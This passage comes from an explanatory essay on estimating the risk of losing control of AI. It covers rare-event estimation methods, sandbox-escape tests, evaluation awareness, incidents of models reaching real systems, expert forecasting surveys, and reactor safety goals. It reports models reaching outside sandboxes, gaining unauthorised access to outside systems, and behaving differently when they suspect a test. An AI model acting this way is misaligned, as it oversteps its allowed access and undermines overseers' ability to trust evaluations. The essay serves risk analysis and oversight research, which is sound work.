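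Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used importance sampling, a standard statistical technique for rare events. One deliberately draws inputs that make the event common, then gives each occurrence a smaller weight to correct for this. If an input x has probability p(x) in the original distribution and q(x) in the new one, its weight is p(x)/q(x). Suppose that 1 input in a million causes some behaviour, and that the new distribution makes all such inputs 100,000 times as common. About 100 of 1,000 draws then show the behaviour, and the estimate is:

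(100 × 10⁻⁵) / 1,000 = 10⁻⁶

Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating the probability that a very small model would produce one particular word or word fragment next. They ran each model 4.3 billion times to find the true probabilities, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling was the most accurate, but it depends on finding inputs that cause the behaviour, so they also tried a method that does not need such inputs. It splits the model's internal activity on each run into two parts and recombines parts from different runs as if they were independent, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

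Such methods are also hard to check. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that Wu and Hilton's measure of error fails when a method estimates zero, and that their correction for this requires knowing the true probabilities, which someone estimating a real risk would not know.

Methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs have improved quickly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes estimating the probability of harmful outputs, at around 1 in 10,000, from only 500 samples drawn from deliberately unsafe versions of a model. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's weights to make a chosen event more common, and tested this on events as rare as 1 in a billion. For events below 1 in 10 million in their smaller model, 95 per cent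 of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Even their larger model was small, at 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates takes so many runs.

All these methods require a precise description of the event and of the inputs. A program can check whether an agent deleted a database, but not whether humanity has lost control, because that depends on what people and other systems do after the model acts. The methods are better suited to single steps in a risk model, such as an agent trying to copy its own weights.

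### Rates from staged tests

Some unauthorised actions are common enough to count directly. Companies often confine an AI agent to a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to let it reach only what its task requires. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gives its models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish.

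*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, reached outside the sandbox in 21 to 32 per cent of more than 1,700 scenarios. They used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent, compared with 25.8 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. In a separate evaluation of more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5.2 used material from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

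The newest models therefore overstep their limits in about 1, 3 or 30 per cent of cases, depending on what counts as overstepping. The improvement between models is clearer. If the scenarios are independent, the sampling error on the 3.1 per cent figure is less than one percentage point, so chance cannot explain the fall from 39 per cent. As with reactor designs, comparisons under the same conditions are more reliable than absolute figures.

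The absolute rate depends on how the scenarios were written, and equally realistic instructions could have produced a very different one. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed how often models reached outside by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Adding a description of the sandbox and six explicit rules made every model at least 68 per cent less likely to reach outside. Anthropic also ran the models without the safeguards in its released products, and cautions that the results are not rates of escape in real use.

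To get a rate in use, one would need to know how often such situations arise:

rate in use = (share of tasks like those tested × rate in those tasks) + (share of other tasks × rate in those)

Suppose that a model misuses outside material, such as a password or a file, in 1 per cent of tempting situations and never otherwise. The rate of misuse in real use would be 1 in 10,000 tasks if 1 task in 100 is tempting, but 1 in a million if only 1 task in 10,000 is. Even an accurate rate of misuse would not be a probability of losing control, since most misuse would presumably lead to nothing worse.

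### Models that suspect a test

A further difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. (An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.)

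A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic, based partly on the model's internal activity. Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this awareness makes the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

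The missing estimate could matter a great deal. Let s be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test. The rate that testers observe is:

observed rate = s × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose that testers see misbehaviour in 1 per cent of runs and the model suspects a test in 96 per cent. If suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour, the rate in use could also be 1 per cent. But if the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, all the misbehaviour comes from the other 4 per cent of runs, and the rate in those is 0.01 ÷ 0.04, or 25 per cent. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 1 per cent estimate more precise but would not show which explanation is right. To find out, testers would have to make the tests harder to recognise, or vary how strongly the model suspects a test and see whether its behaviour changes too.

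An AI model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, a problem reactor engineers did not have with pumps and valves. A pump may fail in an accident because the test did not reproduce the heat or flooding, but it cannot recognise a test and run better. A model may also be less careful with a real system if it mistakes it for a simulation.

### Incidents without a denominator

In several incidents in 2026, AI models that were supposed to work only in isolation or on simulated targets reached real systems. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, disclosed three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an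 outside organisation's systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident. All four happened in evaluations built by the same partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the models online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case, in which the UK institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

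It is tempting to turn these counts into rates:

| Source of the count | Incidents | Runs or transcripts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's evaluation of Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | about 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search | 3 | 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's widest search | 4 | 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The highest rate is about 25 million times the lowest, mostly because the denominators count different things. Every run in the UK evaluation combined internet access with a security task. Anthropic's widest search covered training environments, evaluations unrelated to security and many other logs, and the model probably had no opportunity to reach anyone's systems in a large share of these. A useful denominator would count the occasions when a model could have overstepped and had some reason to. The 141,000 transcripts come closest, because Anthropic believed the model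 could have reached the internet in them, but that search missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

The incident counts are also uncertain. Anthropic's widest search first picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, then used Claude to review them. It found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is some evidence that the search works, but a search with a 50% chance of detecting each incident would still find all four 1 time in 16, so it may have missed others. The search also relied on a Claude model to judge the conduct of Claude models.

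The four incidents are also not independent. They involved the same partner and the same type of mistake, much as one tsunami led to all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Correcting the configuration might prevent any repetition, and the past rate would then greatly overstate the future one. But the next failure of isolation might have a different cause and affect thousands of runs before anyone noticed.

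The incidents are better evidence about particular assumptions. They show that a test can lack a boundary its operators believe is there, and that a model may then act on real systems. An analyst who had put the chance of this near zero should raise that estimate. The incidents provide much less evidence about whether people could regain control from a system that was trying to keep it.

Anthropic encouraged other companies to carry out similar reviews. The results would be comparable only if each company reported how many incidents it found, how many runs had real access, and how well its search detected known cases.

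### From evidence to "low"

Developers have to combine this evidence into an overall judgement, which Anthropic expresses in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 called the model's alignment risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The company also rated Mythos 5 "very low", though its summary gave the rating as "low" until Anthropic (2026) corrected it in June. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because the disclosures had made the company less certain.

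These summaries attach no probability to either word, so a reader can see that the incidents made Anthropic more worried, but not whether its estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold. The reader also can't compare "low" with a reactor's core damage frequency or with the 1968 limits for nuclear weapons. Using words avoids the false precision of a figure like the Reactor Safety Study's, which is an advantage when nobody can defend a number. But it also makes an estimate hard to disprove. When American generals called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion "negligible" in 1958, nobody could have shown from the record that they were wrong.

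Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the reasoning in more detail. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment, present throughout a model's behaviour but still undiscovered, is "very unlikely". It bases this on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, the training the models actually received, and tests of the finished models. Taken individually, two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely".

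Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable if they can fail separately. But a model that concealed its aims whenever it suspected a test could pass the assessment of the finished model, and if its predecessors had done the same, the experience with them would be misleading too. The report lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, reviewed the August report and concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. Reviewers can find weak evidence or faulty reasoning behind a rating, but they cannot tell readers what probability "low" stands for unless the developer has defined the word.

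Littlewood and Strigini's work gives an idea of how far a good record alone could go. They considered a development method that had succeeded in all n of its past uses. Starting from ignorance, and treating each use as an independent trial of the same kind, the expected probability of success next time is:

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose that a company has built ten models and none was severely misaligned. The formula gives a probability of 11/12 that the next one won't be either, which leaves a risk of about 8 per cent. The risk would fall to 1 per cent only after 98 such models, and a much more capable model may not be the same kind of trial. A developer that calls the risk "very low" therefore has to rely heavily on its tests, its understanding of training and its experts' judgement.

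## Surveys, forecasting tournaments and the dispute over subjective probabilities

Another way to use experts' judgement is to ask them for a probability. AI Impacts, a research group in California, has run the largest such surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, of researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. It asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The Texas Orator's *Our Final Invention?* (2024) quotes the wording of the worst outcome as "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median researcher gave it 5 per cent in each survey.

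In 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part, AI Impacts also put three narrower questions to different random groups:

| Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI causes the same within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Of the three questions, the one about inability to control AI is the closest to loss of control. Its median was twice as high as the median for extinction or disempowerment by AI from any cause, which is impossible for consistent probabilities because failing to control AI is only one of those causes. Each researcher saw only one version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The means are also well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers,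 so a journalist could truthfully report either 5 or 19 per cent from the same survey.

Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited in 2023 replied. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the results are too high by an unknown amount.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, wanted more considered answers. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events a year or two ahead. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, and could earn money for persuasive arguments. Because a correct forecast of extinction could not be rewarded afterwards, the institute also paid participants for predicting one another's answers.

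For extinction caused by AI by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, the results were:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight, but the AI experts disagreed even more among themselves, with the upper quartile of their answers 48 times the lower quartile.

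The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. The ratio between their estimates, however, is nearly the same for both risks. Nuclear experts put extinction through nuclear war at 0.55 per cent and superforecasters at 0.074 per cent, a factor of seven. Participants who gave high figures for AI tended to give high figures for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons too, so some of the disagreement about AI is a more general disagreement about how fragile humanity is.

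The experts were not a random sample either. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which prioritises extinction risks, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas about the future.

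A side experiment gives more reason to doubt such numbers. When the institute asked members of the public for the risk of extinction as odds ("1 in …") instead of a percentage, their estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write "1 per cent" on one form and "1 in a million" on the other. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even if the ratio between the two formats were a thousand times smaller, it would still be a factor of a thousand, whereas the groups' estimates differ by a factor of eight.

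Few participants changed their minds during four months of argument. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought and had little fear of soon being proved wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether a test would show that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of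 the gap. The groups disagreed largely about timing, since their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would do humanity severe harm in that period, such as extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being.

Their definition of existential catastrophe would also exclude many losses of control. It covered only extinction and cases where the world economy stayed below 1 trillion dollars a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. AI systems could take permanent control of a rich and populous world without meeting that definition.

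### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The tournament included questions about the near future so that the Forecasting Research Institute could later check who had forecast well. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to be settled, out of 172. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four such measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

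The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the experts even more so. Individuals in both groups did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change, though the median of all the forecasts was more accurate than most individual forecasters.

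Accuracy on these 38 questions had almost no correlation with estimates of catastrophe. Some correlation might have been expected, because forecasters who think AI will advance slowly have less reason to worry about it, but the test was small and only a few of the questions were about AI. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower risk estimates, but that skill is not much evidence that they can predict events over the coming century.

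Superforecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The tournament's figures are now four years old and predate ChatGPT. In 2025 the institute began regular surveys of a standing panel that includes 339 experts, mainly computer scientists, economists, and people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel.

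One early result shows how easily wording can go wrong, even when specialists write the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each of several descriptions of AI progress. It first reported the answers as probabilities that each description would come true, then corrected this after readers complained, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. A panellist who was certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 23 per cent, even though she saw almost no chance that most of the panel would choose it.

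The latest figures on catastrophe come from May and June 2026 and appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Here a catastrophe means that AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In September the institute began asking four leading AI models a similar question, and published both sets of answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The medians were:

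| Who forecast, and on what condition | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if it is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, no condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Four AI models, no condition | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

In 2022 the tournament's AI experts put the probability of a catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 12 per cent, and its superforecasters put it at about 2 per cent. The new experts are mostly different people, so their figure of 5 per cent doesn't mean that experts have become less worried. That figure also includes deaths from deliberate misuse and leaves out any loss of control without mass deaths, so it isn't an estimate of the probability of losing control.

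The AI models have the kind of record people look for in a forecaster. In July 2026 one of them matched superforecasters on the institute's own test. But the four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent, and they presumably draw on many human estimates, so they are hardly independent. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but thinks researchers still have to learn how far that skill declines on unusual ones.

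A different panel gave much higher numbers because it counted smaller events as catastrophes. According to *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the definition of a catastrophe as over a million deaths, over 100 billion dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A hurricane can cost 100 billion dollars, so these experts could still agree with every figure in the table above.

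### What individuals have said

Individuals' estimates have the same problem, and they change as people repeat them. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he thought this more than 10 per cent likely "within the next decade". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept the ten-year period. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted Hubinger correctly but a few lines later gave the date as 2030, as did The Irish Times' headline *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). If a 10 per cent risk were spread evenly over the ten years, the risk by the end of 2030 would be about 4.4 per cent.

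The event being estimated can also change from one forecast or report to the next. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly", and even the Forecasting Research Institute has since described this as an estimate of human extinction. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at 50 per cent. A month later the safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic also gave a figure of 50 per cent, but the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) leaves it unclear what humanity is at risk of.

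People also react very differently to these estimates. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave her estimate of 15 per cent as evidence of her optimism. A blogger quoted in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* put the risk of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6 per cent and thought it insane that the risk was so high.

Hubinger's remark annoyed several writers. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocked the habit of making up a number when there are too many considerations to hold in one's head. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that the public takes an alignment scientist's "10%" as an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the fullest version of this case two years earlier.

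### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* criticises governments' use of these forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to researchers or companies making forecasts for their own use, but they argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a number with no method behind it cannot provide one. If two people announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years, an official would ask to see their evidence before acting.

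Probability estimates are usually based on past cases. An insurer can predict a driver's risk from similar drivers, and choosing a somewhat different group might change the estimate by 20 per cent. For extinction through AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these is evidence about whether someone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that every event is unique to some degree and that choosing a reference class always requires judgement, but they think AI is much less like past cases than a war or a currency crisis is.

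Theory can sometimes replace past cases. No asteroid impact in recorded history has been powerful enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin harvests everywhere. The closest equivalent for AI uses the amount of computation in a brain to predict when human-level systems will arrive. Its assumptions are far weaker, and even if they were right, the method would give a date but no information about control.

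Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have only personal judgement to rely on. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the tournament participants' written reasons, they found speculation that anybody might offer, for example that an AI system might persuade its operators to hand over critical equipment, or that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Forecasters are sensible to allow for errors in their own arguments, but this adjustment is also a guess, because no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong.

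They also suspect that the guesses are too high. People often go into AI research because they believe it will change the world, and in the AI safety community a high estimate can be a sign of commitment. Forecasting as a hobby also attracts people who worry about extinction. Election forecasters with a similar bias would be found out after a few elections, but there are no results to check these guesses against.

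One of their arguments for an upward bias fails. They point out that under common scoring rules, a forecaster who is unsure whether a risk is tiny or large does best by reporting the mean of her range rather than the median, which is usually lower. But the mean is the right answer for a single event, as it was with the averages in Bates's survey.

### Two forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record cannot show whether they overstate rare risks, and demonstrate this with two hypothetical forecasters, F and G. They are responding to the idea that a good record might justify trusting someone who cannot explain a forecast.

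Suppose two forecasters, F and G, predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that he never goes below 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is clearly better, but how many forecasts would it take for this to show in their scores?

Two scoring rules are common. If a forecaster gives an event the probability q, they are:

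logarithmic score = ln(q) if it happens, ln(1 − q) if it does not (higher is better)

Brier score = (1 − q)² if it happens, q² if it does not (lower is better)

Write ε for G's minimum of 0.01. F and G differ only on the 1 per cent of questions where the true probability is below ε, and even there they differ only slightly. Averaged over all questions, F's advantage is:

logarithmic: about ε²/4 = 0.000025

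Brier: about ε³/3 = 0.0000003

Luck affects the scores far more than F's advantage does. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the random error in an average of N scores is about √(0.1/N). F's advantage stands out only when this error is smaller than it. That takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, under the logarithmic rule, and 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, under the Brier rule. They conclude that nobody could ever detect such a forecaster from his record.

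The numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions. If one of them happens to get a run of surprising events, that luck swamps everything else. Had both answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99 per cent of them, and the luck would cancel. Only the difference between their scores would matter. Under the logarithmic rule its variance is also about ε²/4, so for a 95 per cent chance that F comes out ahead:

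N ≈ 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² ≈ 11/ε² ≈ 110,000

The Brier rule gives about 80,000 questions, so the large gap between the two rules also disappears. If the organisers asked only about events with true probabilities below 1 per cent, about a thousand questions would be enough.

This is a large correction, but the tournament's 172 questions are still too few to measure skill at forecasting rare events. The correction does mean that researchers could measure this skill if they set out to, especially now that AI models can answer thousands of questions. By the rule of three, if G had given a probability of 1 per cent to each of 300 independent events and none had happened, his figure would look too high. Rejecting a figure of 1 in 10,000 in the same way would take 30,000 events.

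Forecasters' existing records are poor evidence of how well they predict rare events. Superforecasters earned their reputation in tournaments whose organisers deliberately chose questions about events that seemed 10 to 90 per cent likely, so success there hardly shows that someone can tell 0.38 per cent from 3 per cent. Records over long periods are also missing. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a review that found no good data on whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to distant events.

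Even if somebody collected 100,000 rare events, they would be floods, bankruptcies and coups. A forecaster who did well on them would have shown that she doesn't exaggerate small risks in general. Her record would support her estimate for superintelligence only as far as superintelligence resembles those events, which is the reference class problem again.

### The replies

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and previously for the Forecasting Research Institute, defended putting numbers on unique events. Words such as "unlikely", or a company's "very low", mean different things to different people. Numbers also let people follow a changing situation. In mid-December 2021 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34 per cent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent by 11 February, while some commentators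 were still ruling out an invasion. The invasion began on 24 February.

The example supports forecasting wars more than it supports forecasting AI risk, because the forecasters could watch troops gathering at a border, armies had invaded neighbours many times before, and the outcome was known within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor had already agreed that people can give probabilities to unique events. They deny that the AI estimates are good enough for governments to rely on.

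Hickman's essay unintentionally provides a better argument for using numbers. She imagines someone who puts the probability of extinction through AI at 1 in a million, gives a 1 per cent chance to a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate of extinction to 1 in 1,000 if the attack happened. These beliefs contradict each other, because the attack scenario alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the stated total. The same beliefs would have sounded reasonable if expressed in words ("almost impossible", "unlikely", "I'd be more worried then").

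Aryeh Englander, commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor urge governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. They answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. This political principle is respectable and may be right, but it is a rule for making decisions when evidence is missing, and it doesn't show that the risk is low. Someone who thinks that the burden lies with whoever endangers other people will reach the opposite conclusion from the same lack of evidence.

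A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, would go further and say that nobody can avoid using a probability, because every decision implies one. Suppose that a precaution costs C and would remove a fraction r of the risk of a loss L. On average it is worth taking if:

p × r × L > C, or p > C / (r × L)

Suppose a precaution costs 1 billion dollars and would halve the probability p of losing 1 trillion. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost only if p is above 0.2 per cent. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though p were below 0.2 per cent, even if no one there has ever estimated p. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes a similar argument against philosophers who dismiss the danger. It argues that they must either be confident that the risk is negligible or think people should ignore a risk that is not, and that both positions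 are unreasonable.

The argument is sound, but it shows only which side of the threshold a decision falls on, not which side is correct. Complete ignorance does not determine a probability either. Someone who knows nothing might say that catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and settle on 50 per cent. Or she might list four things that could each prevent it, give each an even chance of failing, and get 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses a model with layers of this kind and argues that ignorance should lead to a higher figure than one might first think, because of the way the layers are related. He also distinguishes risk, where one can estimate the odds, from uncertainty, where one cannot.

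Malcolm Sharpe, another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, raised a problem that affects low and high estimates equally. The risk from AI depends on human action from the start, unlike an asteroid's path, which people can change only by trying to deflect it. A forecaster may give a low figure because she expects governments to step in, and some members of the 2026 panel did expect early disasters to lead to protective rules before anything worse happened. If a government then did nothing because the figure was low, the forecast would lose its basis. Forecasters can avoid this only by specifying what people will do in each forecast, as the panel did for AI progress by giving separate figures for slow and rapid progress.

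Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the numbers survives these replies. There is no good reference class for losing control of a superintelligence and no theory from which to calculate the probability, and nobody has a forecasting record that would justify trusting an estimate of 3 per cent over one of 0.38 per cent. Their claim that exaggeration can never be detected is too strong. Their advice against restricting AI does not follow from these points and needs separate arguments about the benefits and drawbacks of restrictions.

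Narayanan and Kapoor are happier with forecasts of milestones, such as AI's economic effects, that can be checked within a few years. Much of the institute's expert panel is devoted to such questions, and Narayanan co-authored its 2025 report.

### Gowers tries to work it out

In summer 2026 Jacob Tsimerman announced, straight after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He then asked the mathematician Timothy Gowers to advise his new institute. That October, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) described trying to decide how worried to be, and said he had accepted because he did not know. He had avoided the subject until then, partly because he feared what he would have to do if he came to believe in, say, a 30 per cent chance of extinction within five years.

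Gowers gives one calculation in support of Tsimerman's plan. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of multiplication, since a small guessed probability times an enormous loss can justify almost anything. The calculation requires only the change in the risk, not its level, but there is no record from which to estimate either.

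The rest of his approach depends less on numbers. He sorts the arguments into layers, starting with the objections that occur to people at once, then the standard replies, then the answers to those replies, and so on. In a recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, he had argued that an AI system would have to want things before it could want to kill anyone. He now places his arguments from that time in the first layer, among objections that people who know the subject have long been able to answer. He asks those who dismiss the danger to find out what the replies are and answer them, but he doesn't try to convince readers of any particular level of risk, because he is too uncertain himself. Readers can check whether an objection has been answered, but they have no way to check a median estimate of 5 per cent.

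## From an estimate to a decision

Regulators in other industries also have to make decisions with estimates they don't fully trust. The record of reactor accidents gives good reason to doubt very low estimates of core damage frequency, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used such estimates for decades.

### Safety goals for reactors and aircraft

The best-known American goal is a core damage frequency of no more than 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) per reactor per year. With about 95 reactors in the country, that would allow roughly one such accident a century. It is easy to mistake this for a legal limit, but the NRC's safety goals of 1986 did not even contain it. Their numerical targets concerned health. For people living near a plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent of their risk of dying in all other accidents. The second risk was about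 5 in 10,000 a year, so the target was:

0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 2 million a year

A reactor that damaged its core once in 10,000 years would meet this target if each accident had no more than a 1 in 200 chance of killing a given neighbour.

According to an NRC paper (1997), one commissioner suggested the figure of 10⁻⁴ in his separate views on the 1986 policy, and the agency's safety advisers proposed it the following year as a subsidiary objective. The advisers later wanted to make it a full safety goal. In June 2000 the NRC's commissioners refused to adopt even a general aim of preventing core damage, without a number, as a safety goal. One consideration in the voting record (NRC, 2000) was that the agency exists to protect the public and the environment, while the safety of the reactor as such is its owner's responsibility. According to another NRC paper, the safety goals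 are for general use and not for "specific licensing decisions". An owner who calculated a frequency of 2 in 10,000 would have to explain the result but would not have broken a legal limit.

In 2026 the NRC introduced an optional licensing route, Part 53. According to Mondaq, risk assessment is central to the new route but mostly a supplement under the older ones, and applicants propose their own risk measures and targets. Part 53 also replaces design criteria written for water-cooled reactors with objectives that other designs can meet in their own way, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. Some requirements remain fixed. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) mentions a radiation limit of 25 rem over two hours near the plant in the accidents that a design must withstand. Applicants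 must also provide defence in depth, or several layers of protection in case one fails. Under both the old and new routes, the applicant has to make the case for safety.

Aircraft manufacturers face a similar burden in meeting their limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. European rules add that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is. An airliner must also be able to climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, even if its manufacturer can show that engines hardly ever fail.

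### Fixed requirements alongside probabilities

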